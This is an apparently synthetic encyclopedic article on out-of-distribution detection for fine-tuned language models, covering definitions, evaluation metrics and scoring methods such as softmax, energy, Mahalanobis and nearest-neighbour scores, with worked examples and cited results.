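# Out-of-distribution detection in fine-tuned language models

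## What it means for an input to be out of distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the data a model was trained on. For language models, it mostly concerns fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a model pretrained on a broad body of text and trains it further on a smaller dataset for one job. Inputs from the same source as that smaller dataset are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from elsewhere are OOD. A detector scores every input, and the system refuses or hands off those that score too low.

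A developer fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa on film reviews to label them positive or negative. If someone then pastes in a cooking recipe, the classifier still returns one of the two labels, even though neither makes sense.

The layers of the fine-tuned model turn the recipe into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in RoBERTa's base version. A small final layer, the classifier head, turns the embedding into one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the logits are 3.0 for positive and −0.5 for negative, softmax gives 0.97 and 0.03. The two probabilities must add up to one, so the head cannot output "neither". This is one reason high confidence on unfamiliar text is common.

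The detector works alongside the head and computes an OOD score S(x) from something the model has already produced, such as the probabilities or the embedding. A higher score means the input is closer to the ID data, though some papers reverse the sign. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) uses a decision rule with a threshold λ, which accepts x if S(x) ≥ λ and refuses it otherwise. Setting λ takes only ID data. The developer scores, say, 1,000 held-out film reviews and sets λ so that the lowest 50 scores fall below it and the other 950 pass. If the recipe scores below λ, the user gets a notice instead of a label.

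The same scheme covers models that write text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) also uses the example of a recipe given to a model that summarises news. Much smaller shifts can cause failures too. The paper cites an earlier observation that a summariser trained on BBC articles tended to output "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles.

### The fine-tuning data as the reference

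"In distribution" is relative to some body of data. Uppaal and colleagues state in a footnote that they mean the downstream dataset, not the pretraining data, and most work on fine-tuned models uses the same reference. If the pretraining data were the reference, very little ordinary English would count as OOD. RoBERTa's pretraining text, for example, was diverse enough that it almost certainly included recipes.

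Pretraining makes it harder to define what is out of distribution. A recipe may be unrelated to the fine-tuning task but familiar from pretraining, so the network can still give it a sensible embedding. If a model has no narrow fine-tuning set, it is unclear what the reference distribution should be. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs as having become blurry for models trained on web-scale text. According to *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing large language models, such models have no clearly defined task boundaries, so the usual notion of a shift fits them badly. Some researchers therefore collect text published after a given date, which a model with an earlier training cut-off cannot have seen. These collections become outdated as newer models appear.

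Vision researchers had the same problem with CLIP, a model that matches images to text and has vast knowledge from pretraining. They dropped the training distribution from the definition, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Instead, the user supplies a list of class names, and any image outside those classes is OOD. For a fine-tuned text classifier, the labelled dataset supplies the classes.

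Detection is still useful for large models. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, note that new tasks keep arising after a model's knowledge cut-off. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, add that even very large models can be confident and wrong on rare cases and adversarial inputs.

Formal definitions of OOD differ. Hofmann and colleagues call an input x OOD when p_ID(x) < ε, where p_ID is the probability density of ID inputs and ε is a cut-off. An OOD score need not equal this density, but ideally it ranks inputs in the same order. Under this definition, a film review in heavy dialect may count as OOD even though it comes from the ID source. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) classes such cases under anomaly or outlier detection and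 keeps "OOD" for inputs from a different distribution.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, defines the term for whole distributions. One distribution is OOD relative to another if some region holds nearly all of its probability and almost none of the other's. The paper's example from text is a sentence unrelated to films, given to a model that predicts how positive a film review is. Real datasets often overlap more than this definition allows. Most experiments label everything from one dataset (or one set of classes) ID and everything from another OOD, without estimating the densities.

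### Semantic and background shift, near and far OOD

Which detector works depends a good deal on how the OOD data differ from the ID data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides a text's features into semantic features φ_s, which vary with the label, and background features φ_b, which do not. In symbols, p(x) = p(φ_s)·p(φ_b), and p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b) for every label y.

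Semantic shift is a change in the semantic features, φ_s, typically because the input belongs to a class that the fine-tuning labels do not cover. For example, a flight-booking system might receive a request for meal vouchers. Background shift is a change in the background features, φ_b, while the labels still apply. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews can be given GoodReads book reviews, where praise sounds much the same but "book" replaces "movie". Background shift is also called "non-semantic shift" or "covariate shift".

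Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the split between background and semantic features is a simplification. They give genre as an example of a background feature, but if reviewers are harsher on horror films, genre carries information about the label and is partly a semantic feature.

Another set of terms describes how far OOD inputs are from the ID data. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan et al., 2023) defines near OOD as new classes from the same domain, and far OOD as text from a different domain. Its near-OOD example uses banking requests: "I would like to make a transfer" is ID and "What is in my bank accounts?" is OOD. Its far-OOD example contrasts sentences from film reviews with questions such as "Who was the first American in space?". Near OOD is usually harder to detect.

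The distinction between semantic and background shift does not match the one between near and far OOD exactly. The banking example is a semantic shift with roughly the same background, while far OOD inputs tend to differ in both. The recipe is far OOD because it contains neither film vocabulary nor an opinion of a film. Arora and colleagues would exclude it because it is meant for a different task, reasoning that users generally know what a system is for. Their criterion would also exclude many of the dataset pairs on which researchers report far-OOD results.

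Authors also disagree about individual pairs of datasets. SST-2 and IMDB both contain film reviews with sentiment labels, but SST-2 has short snippets and IMDB has full reviews. Uppaal and colleagues fine-tune on IMDB and count SST-2 as OOD, a case of background shift. Liu and colleagues use SST-2 as the ID set and leave IMDB out of their OOD sets because both are sentiment tasks. Zhang and colleagues assign OOD datasets for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 image classes, to the near or far group by how well detectors do on them rather than by content, which makes near OOD harder by construction.

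Statisticians use broader terms, which Yang and colleagues apply to foundation models. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), while p(y | x) stays fixed, and corresponds roughly to background shift. Label shift changes how common each label is, as when negative reviews become more frequent. Concept shift changes the right answer for a given input. For example, a model trained before 2023 may answer Paris Saint-Germain when asked which team Messi plays for, although he joined Inter Miami that year. A detector that scores one input at a time has little evidence of label shift or concept shift, because each input can look ordinary.

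### Generalisation, calibration and abstention

OOD generalisation means giving correct answers on shifted inputs, while OOD detection means flagging them, and the two aims can conflict. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 and tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. The model labelled 94.4% of the reviews correctly, slightly above its 93.8% accuracy on SST-2, but a perfect OOD detector would have rejected them all.

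Arora and colleagues also study the pair SNLI and RTE, two datasets for natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The accuracy of a model fine-tuned on SNLI fell from 90.1% on SNLI's test data to 67.5% on RTE, so refusal looks more attractive for this pair. For shifts that are mostly background, they suggest that domain adaptation, which uses data from the new domain to improve the model there, may be a better response than detection. In safety-critical uses such as healthcare, they favour abstaining because a wrong answer does more harm.

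The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) offers a definition in which OOD inputs are those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Under this definition, the Yelp reviews need not be OOD, and an input's status depends on the model. In standard evaluations, however, it depends only on the task and the training dataset, as *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) observes. These evaluations therefore give a detector the same credit for rejecting a Yelp review whether or not the classifier would have labelled it correctly.

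Zhang and colleagues test a compromise called full-spectrum detection. Inputs with a covariate shift, such as a blurry photo of a dog, count as ID if their labels still apply, and only inputs from new classes count as OOD. Every method they tried performed considerably worse in this setting than in the standard one.

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence in its predicted labels matches how often they are right, so about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. A calibrated classifier that does well on Yelp should be confident on Yelp, so its confidence won't distinguish Yelp from SST-2. Arora and colleagues found roughly this. The highest softmax probability separated the two datasets with an AUROC (a measure defined below, on which 50% is guessing) of only 57.5%. In their decomposition, p(y | x) is proportional to p(φ_s | y)·p(φ_b | y)·p(y) by Bayes' rule, and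 the factor p(φ_b | y) drops out because φ_b does not depend on the label. If the assumptions hold, no improvement in calibration will make confidence respond to a pure background shift.

Abstaining is an action, and unfamiliar input is only one reason for it. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in large language models, considers whether a question is answerable, how confident the model is, and whether a response would accord with human values. Selective classification (or selective prediction), in which a system declines inputs whose label is in doubt, is the form of abstention closest to OOD detection. A review that praises the acting but criticizes the script might score 0.52 for positive and 0.48 for negative. The review is ID but hard to classify, so a selective classifier might decline it and still accept the recipe, which is OOD but scored 0.97.

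Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, put both problems into one rule. Write P_in and P_out for the ID and OOD distributions, c_in for the cost of refusing an ID input and c_out for the cost of accepting an OOD one. The best policy refuses x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − max_y P_in(y | x)) + c_out · P_out(x) / P_in(x) > c_in.

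The left-hand side adds uncertainty about the label to a ratio of densities. When c_out is zero, only the uncertainty remains, which gives selective classification: the system rejects the mixed review and accepts the recipe. The decisions reverse in OOD detection, where c_in + c_out is one and only the ratio remains. In practice, nobody knows P_out in advance, so detectors that use only ID data have to substitute something for the ratio, and each substitute relies on an assumption about what the OOD inputs will look like.

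Deployed systems receive both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) studied question-answering models that must decide when to abstain on such a mixture. The models' highest softmax probability indicated correctness well on familiar data but was too high on unfamiliar data. The habit of treating error detection and out-of-distribution detection as one problem may come partly from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which defined them separately but proposed the highest softmax probability as the baseline for both.

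### AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that accepts every input is 99% accurate. Researchers mostly report three other metrics.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose four ID inputs score 9, 8, 7 and 4, and four OOD inputs score 6, 3, 2 and 1. The ID input scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible ID-OOD pairs, all except the pair 4 and 6, so AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

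FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs. Lower is better. With only four ID inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold must drop to 4. That threshold also accepts one of the four OOD inputs, which has a score of 6, so FPR95 is 0.25 even though the AUROC is a high 0.94.

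AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. With one class treated as positive, precision is the share of inputs the detector labels positive that really are, and recall is the share of all positives that it finds. In the example, AUPR is 0.95 whichever class is positive. If each ID input is copied ten times, so that OOD inputs are rare, AUROC stays the same. AUPR rises to 0.99 with ID as the positive class and falls to 0.82 with OOD as the positive class, because the detector must now wrongly flag ten ID inputs with score 4 to find the last OOD input. Hendrycks and Gimpel report a real case with IMDB as ID and customer reviews of products as OOD. AUROC was 95%, and AUPR was 99% or 60% depending on the positive class. A random detector would have scored an AUPR of 89% or 11%, so the 60% is arguably more impressive.

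Papers differ on which class is positive, and the figure at 95% changes meaning with it.

| Source | A higher score means | Positive class | The figure at 95% counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppaal and colleagues | more like ID | ID | OOD inputs accepted |
| Liu and colleagues | more like ID | ID | OOD inputs accepted |
| Arora and colleagues | more like ID | OOD | ID inputs refused |
| Zhang and colleagues | more like OOD | OOD | ID inputs refused |

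Liu and colleagues' FAR@95 and Arora and colleagues' FAR95 both stand for "false alarm rate", but they count opposite errors and can differ a lot. If the OOD score of 6 in the example were 7.5, accepting every ID input would still let in one of the four OOD inputs, a rate of 0.25, but refusing every OOD input would now mean refusing two of the four ID inputs, a rate of 0.50. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

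### KL divergence

Many of the training methods that bear on detection rely on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) ).

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping them can change its value. For the recipe, P is (0.97, 0.03). If Q is the uniform distribution (0.5, 0.5), KL(P‖Q) is 0.56 with natural logarithms, while KL(Q‖P) is 1.08. The second value is larger because it gives much more weight to the label that has almost no probability under P.

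The divergence can serve as an OOD score. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that results from the softmax output's divergence from uniform closely tracked those from the highest probability. With two labels, both scores rise with the larger probability, so they rank inputs identically.

More often, KL divergence is used as a penalty during training, but "KL penalty" can mean different things. The penalty can apply to the latent code (a random vector, computed from the input, from which the model predicts the label), to the model's outputs relative to the pretrained model's, to the weights relative to a prior distribution, or to predictions for unfamiliar text relative to a uniform distribution.

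## Scores from a classifier's outputs and embeddings

A score based on a classifier's logits needs only the fine-tuned model. A score based on the embedding also needs a record of where the ID data lie in embedding space, but it detects more OOD inputs in most comparisons on RoBERTa-size text models. These scores don't change the model, so a developer can add any of them after fine-tuning.

### Maximum softmax probability

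The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016. If f_y(x) is the logit for label y,

S_MSP(x) = max_y p(y | x), where p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

The recipe from the previous section scores 0.97. The detector accepts or rejects it based on how the film reviews score. If 95% of the reviews score above 0.98, the detector rejects the recipe, even though 0.97 looks nearly certain.

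Hendrycks and Gimpel relied on this relative comparison. When they fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, its confidence averaged 91%, yet MSP separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%. The score did worse when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. They trained a part-of-speech tagger on Wall Street Journal text and ran it on weblogs, where its confidence averaged 93% and the AUROC was only 61%.

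Ordinary fine-tuning does little to prevent high confidence on unfamiliar text. Every training example has one of the known labels, and the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others widens. No training example penalises a wide gap on unfamiliar text such as a recipe. Softmax then exponentiates the logits, which turns moderate gaps into extreme probabilities. Doubling the recipe's gap from 3.5 to 7 would raise the classifier's confidence from 0.97 to 0.999.

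With two labels, the gap between the logits is a linear function of the embedding, so it depends only on how far the embedding lies along one direction. The embedding of a recipe that calls a sauce "wonderful" could lie far along the positive direction while being unlike that of any film review in the other 767 dimensions.

Before pretrained models, text classifiers could be more confident on unfamiliar text than on familiar text, so MSP ranked inputs backwards. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained sentiment classifiers on SST-2 and tested them on five other datasets, including newsgroup posts and photo captions. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, had an AUROC of 17% on the newsgroup posts, meaning it was more confident about a random post than about a random film review roughly five times in six. The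 average AUROC over the five datasets was 54% for the bag-of-words model, 49% for an LSTM with pretrained word2vec vectors, 88% for BERT Base and 89% for RoBERTa Large.

Even these models were far from reliable. At the threshold that caught 95% of the OOD inputs, the RoBERTa detector also rejected 43% of the SST-2 sentences, and the BERT Large detector rejected 31%. (This error rate is the reverse of FPR95 as defined above.) The paper does not establish why pretraining helped so much. The amount of text cannot be the whole explanation, because the GloVe word vectors in some of the weaker models were trained on about 840 billion tokens, while BERT was pretrained on roughly 3 billion.

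The 2020 results are now mainly a starting point. In *VI-OOD*, Zhan, Liu and Wu (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 and tested it on a similar collection of OOD datasets. MSP reached an AUROC of 90%, while scores computed from the same model's embeddings reached 96% to 98%.

### The energy score

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (12, 2) and (3, −7) both have a gap of 10, so both give a confidence of 0.99995. Their overall level, which differs by 9, disappears. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it:

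S_energy(x) = log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

This is the logarithm of the softmax denominator. It is about 12 for the first pair of logits and about 3 for the second. The paper defines energy as the negative of this quantity, so low energy indicates a familiar input. Its definition also includes a temperature, which is set to 1 here.

Taking logarithms in the definition of MSP gives

log S_MSP(x) = max_y f_y(x) − S_energy(x).

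The largest logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. The log of MSP is the largest logit minus the energy score, so much of the difference a detector could use cancels out. In one example from the paper, an image classifier gave an ID photo an MSP of 1.0 and an OOD picture of a house number an MSP of 0.99, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

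Liu, Owens and colleagues also argue that the energy score is aligned with the density of the inputs. If exp(f_y(x)) is treated as an unnormalised joint density of input and label, summing it over the labels gives a quantity proportional to p(x), and the energy score equals log p(x) plus a constant. However, adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the cross-entropy loss, so training does not determine the implied p(x). Two classifiers with identical predictions could therefore rank inputs in opposite orders by energy. Familiar inputs usually get higher logits, but this is an empirical regularity that may be stronger in some models than in others.

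When the ID data was CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, replacing MSP with the energy score cut the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets.

The evidence that energy outperforms softmax scores on text is mixed. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) reports that energy separated known from unknown intents better than softmax scores from the same intent classifier, which sorts requests to a chatbot or voice assistant by what the user wants. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments with RoBERTa-large, both scores had an average AUROC of 94.0% over four ID datasets, and energy had a slightly worse average FPR95 (37.9% against 36.8%). Two of those datasets have only two labels. When one of the two logits is much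 larger than the other, energy is almost the same as the larger logit, so any advantage over softmax has to come from that logit's value.

### Mahalanobis distance

The head reduces 768 numbers to one per label, and whatever it leaves out cannot affect MSP or energy. The Mahalanobis score works on the embedding itself. Lee and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in 2018. To set it up, a developer does the following:

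1. Run the ID training examples through the fine-tuned model and record each embedding z_i.
2. Average the embeddings of each class c to get its mean, μ_c.
3. Subtract from every embedding the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix from all the results: Σ = (1/N) Σ_i (z_i − μ_{y_i})(z_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ, where N is the number of examples and y_i is the label of example i.
4. Invert the covariance matrix.

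For a new input with embedding z, the detector computes the squared distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

S_Maha(x) = − min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The minus sign makes a higher score mean more like the ID data.

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much the ID data vary in it. Suppose the embeddings have two uncorrelated dimensions with variances 4 and 0.25, and the class mean is (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in Euclidean distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The ID data often lie 2 units from the mean along the first axis but hardly ever along the second, so (0, 2) is much stronger evidence of an unfamiliar input.

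The formula assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cluster and that all the clusters have the same shape and orientation. The assumption was originally motivated by the fact that if classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, Bayes' rule gives label probabilities of exactly the softmax form, with linear logits. It therefore seemed reasonable to suppose that a softmax classifier's embeddings roughly fit the assumption.

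The Mahalanobis score assumes that every class's embeddings have the same covariance. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) pointed out that this is often false and asked why the score works anyway. Embeddings in image classifiers tend to spread out from the centre in rays, one per class, so the clusters have different orientations.

Kamoi and Kobayashi analyze the distance using principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered from most to least ID variance. The squared distance is Σ_i y_i²/λ_i, where λ_i is the variance along direction i and y_i is now the input's offset from the mean in that direction, so directions with less variance get more weight. They split this sum in two for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 512-dimensional embeddings, using house-number images as the OOD data.

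| Directions used | Accuracy on the ten classes | AUROC for detection |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| The 9 with most variance | 94.1% | 88.1% |
| The other 503 | 20.5% | 94.1% |

The 503 low-variance directions are nearly useless for classification, where guessing would give 10% accuracy, but the distance along them detects OOD inputs as well as the full distance does. These results suggest that the Mahalanobis score mostly measures whether an input stays within the narrow region that ID data occupy in directions the classifier hardly uses, rather than how confident the classifier is, as it had seemed to.

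If so, class labels should matter little. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested a "marginal" version that needs no labels because it uses a single mean and covariance for all the ID data, and it also scored 93.9%. They reasoned that softmax-based and Mahalanobis scores should complement each other. In one setting, a refined version of MSP had an AUROC of 95.5%, the marginal Mahalanobis score 97.7% and the combination 99.4%. The combination was less reliable when they tuned it on one kind of OOD data and tested it on another. It usually helped, but in one case the marginal score alone had an AUROC of 77% and the combination only 56%.

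### Intent classification

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) applied the score to fine-tuned text models. They used three datasets of requests to dialogue systems. CLINC150 has 150 intents and a separate set of requests that fit none of them. ROSTD has 12 intents, or 3 in a coarser version, and its OOD requests are mostly subjective, vague or emotional. SNIPS has 7 intents and no OOD set, so they held out some intents at random. The figures below are averages over ten runs with RoBERTa.

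| ID data | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 97.1% | 98.4% | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| ROSTD | 99.3% | 99.8% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| ROSTD, coarse | 99.2% | 99.8% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| SNIPS | 95.3% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 11.2% |

Mahalanobis distance performed best on every dataset, though there was little room for improvement on ROSTD. The SNIPS results varied a lot with the choice of held-out intents, and the 11.2% figure has a standard deviation of 10.5 points. Detection was much worse when only one of two similar intents was held out, such as searching for a film screening and searching for a creative work.

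Closely related requests also caused errors on CLINC150. Its only text-message intent is for sending messages, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". Some other errors came from bad labels. For example, the dataset marks a request for today's weather forecast as OOD even though it has a weather intent.

The advantage of Mahalanobis distance over MSP depends on the embeddings. When Podolskiy and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the same tasks, Mahalanobis distance did better than MSP on CLINC150 (95.2% against 94.1%) but worse on SNIPS (87.1% against 93.7%). In the fine-tuned RoBERTa, ID embeddings lay close to their class means, which were almost at right angles to one another and nearly equal in length. The ID data therefore occupied roughly as many dimensions as there were classes.

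When Podolskiy and colleagues broke the Mahalanobis distance into principal components, OOD requests from CLINC150 stood out in the components after the 150th, where ID requests varied little. This matches what Kamoi and Kobayashi found in images. Neither the convolutional network nor RoBERTa before fine-tuning showed this pattern. Euclidean distance, which gives the low-variance components no extra weight, did far worse than every version of the Mahalanobis score.

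### Too few examples for the covariance

Low-variance directions are also the hardest to estimate. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) studied the case where developers have only five or ten examples per intent, which is common when setting up a new chatbot. Five examples for each of ROSTD's 12 intents give 60 embeddings of 768 numbers each. A covariance matrix computed from n points has rank at most n − 1, so at least 709 directions appear to have no variance and the matrix has no inverse.

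The usual workaround is a pseudoinverse, which gives those directions a weight of zero. An input can then deviate along them by any amount without changing its score, so if most of the OOD signal lies there, the score will miss it.

Talur and colleagues checked that the covariance caused the problem and that the embeddings were good enough. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on five examples per intent and got an AUROC of 85% on ROSTD. When they still fine-tuned on five examples per intent but computed the covariance from the full training set of about 30,000 requests, AUROC rose to 99%. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 requests.

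A developer with few examples doesn't have the other 30,000 requests, but shrinkage gets part of the way. It mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ_shrink = (1 − α) Σ + α · (trace(Σ)/d) · I,

where d is the number of dimensions and trace(Σ)/d is the average variance. Every direction then has some variance, and the matrix has an inverse. With α = 0.1, the value that Talur and colleagues used, the variances in the earlier example change from 4 and 0.25 to 3.81 and 0.44, and the squared distances from 1 and 16 to 1.05 and 9.14. Shrinkage thus gives up some sensitivity in the low-variance directions for protection against bad estimates.

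With five examples per intent, shrinkage raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 85% to 94% on ROSTD, from 71% to 95% on its coarse version and from 77% to 90% on SNIPS. It made almost no difference on CLINC150, whose 150 intents still supply 750 examples. With shrinkage, the Mahalanobis score beat energy by less than two points on the first three datasets and trailed it by a tenth of a point on CLINC150. With so little data, energy therefore performs about as well and doesn't require a covariance estimate.

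### Nearest neighbours and cosine similarity

A class can form more than one cluster. Positive reviews of horror films and of children's films might form two, with the class mean in the empty space between them. A text embedded in that space would look in-distribution by its Mahalanobis score, even though no training example is near it.

The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) score avoids this problem by measuring the distance to stored examples. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes it as the distance from the input's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training embeddings. With the sign reversed so that higher means more familiar,

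S_kNN(x) = − ‖z − z_(k)‖,

where z_(k) is that neighbour. Using a k above 1 keeps a single mislabelled or odd training example from making its surroundings look familiar. Lang and colleagues describe k-NN as non-parametric, in contrast to the strong distributional assumption behind Mahalanobis distance. It still assumes that distance in the embedding space is meaningful and that the stored examples cover the ID data reasonably well. Because it uses plain distance, it also gives no extra weight to low-variance directions. In the two-dimensional example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) would differ only through the stored points that happen to lie near them.

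The cosine score compares directions and ignores length:

S_cos(x) = max_i (z · z_i) / (‖z‖ ‖z_i‖).

Zhan and colleagues use an input's maximum cosine similarity to the examples in a held-out ID validation set. Cosine similarity ignores the length of embeddings, so the score suits models in which length carries little information about familiarity. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1 although they lie 9 units apart. If a developer first scales all embeddings to length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the k-NN score with k = 1 and the cosine score rank inputs identically when they use the same stored examples.

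The resources these methods need differ mainly in storage. MSP and energy store only the threshold. For a film-review classifier built on RoBERTa-base, Mahalanobis distance needs two class means and a 768 × 768 matrix, which take about 2.4 megabytes at four bytes per number, regardless of how many reviews were used to compute them. A k-NN detector that keeps the embeddings of all 25,000 IMDB training reviews needs about 77 megabytes, and this grows with the dataset.

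An exact search through those reviews takes about 19 million multiplications per input, while Mahalanobis distance takes about 0.6 million per class. Running a 100-token review through RoBERTa-base takes billions, so at this scale neither score slows the system noticeably. With tens of millions of stored texts, exact search would take more computation than running the model, and a developer would have to store only a sample or use approximate search.

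### When the ranking changes

Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned two models as classifiers and compared four of these scores on them. RoBERTa-large has roughly 350 million parameters, and LLaMA-2-7B, which was built to generate text, has 7 billion. The table shows the AUROC results for SST-2 and for TREC-10, a set of questions labeled by answer type. The OOD inputs came from other datasets.

| Model and ID data | MSP | Energy | Cosine | Mahalanobis |
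|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, SST-2 | 89.9% | 89.8% | 95.7% | 98.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, TREC-10 | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, SST-2 | 78.2% | 70.1% | 89.2% | 46.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, TREC-10 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 98.2% | 84.4% |

Mahalanobis distance performs best on both datasets with RoBERTa-large but worst on both with LLaMA-2-7B, where it does slightly worse than guessing on SST-2. The cosine score drops much less. A shortage of data might explain part of the drop on TREC-10, which has only a few thousand training questions for embeddings of 4,096 numbers, but this is less likely for SST-2, which has tens of thousands of training examples. The shape of the embeddings may be the cause, since a different training objective (VI-OOD, covered in a later section) raised the Mahalanobis result on SST-2 to 95%.

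A similar problem occurs with images. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that Mahalanobis distance worked well on small image datasets but was unstable on ImageNet, and that later work fixed much of this instability by normalising the embeddings. In the paper's own image experiments, the best score depended on both the geometry of the embeddings and the size of the shift. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near OOD, and scores based on embedding geometry became more competitive as the shift grew.

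Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which scores would work well for a new model without using any OOD data. Their predictor takes eight measurements of how tightly the training embeddings cluster by class and how well they align with the head's weights, and it returns a shortlist of scores. Compared with always using the strongest single score, the shortlist cut the average shortfall from the best available score by 55% to 80%. This comparison favours the shortlist, because they counted only its best member and a developer would still have to pick one. For text models, the LLaMA results justify testing several scores before relying on Mahalanobis distance.

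### Which layer to use

All the scores so far use the last layer, but a transformer produces an embedding at every layer. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 and used the embeddings from each of its 24 layers (numbered 0 to 23) to detect posts from 20 Newsgroups. All four scores worked best with the middle layers, around 9 to 13, and did worse with the last layer. The drop was especially large for MSP, which did very well around layer 13. The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of score, since the four scores performed about equally in the middle layers.

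Their explanation resembles Kamoi and Kobayashi's. Fine-tuning adapts the last layer to separate positive from negative reviews, and information that is redundant for that task diminishes before it reaches that layer. This information plausibly includes topic and style, which distinguish a newsgroup post from a film review.

The experiment covers one model and one pair of datasets, and the pair is an easy case of far OOD. Detecting a near-OOD input, such as a banking request that differs from known ones only in its intent, might require the finer distinctions of the later layers. Zhan and colleagues also observed that different layers were useful for different ID datasets. Choosing the layer with the best AUROC requires OOD examples, which most of these methods assume are unavailable.

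Lang and colleagues list two text methods from 2022 that combine layers. One averages the token representations from the intermediate layers into a sentence embedding, and the other trains the intermediate layers to specialise.

Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) compared seven families of vision models in *Mysteries of the Deep* and found that a single intermediate layer rarely beat the last one. This seems to contradict the result for RoBERTa, but the set-up was different because they passed each layer's embedding through the output stage built for the last layer, which puts earlier layers at a disadvantage.

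Averaging the scores of several layers worked better, mostly in CLIP models. Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose the layers without OOD data. They score a set of unlabelled ID images with each candidate combination and keep the one whose scores are most concentrated, measured by the entropy of their histogram. For one CLIP model with ImageNet classes as ID, average FPR95 fell from 42% to 31%. This method needs only ID inputs, so a developer could apply it to a fine-tuned text classifier, but the gains varied so much between vision models that the CLIP figures are a poor basis for predicting the gain there.

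## Comparing a text's likelihood under the fine-tuned and pretrained models

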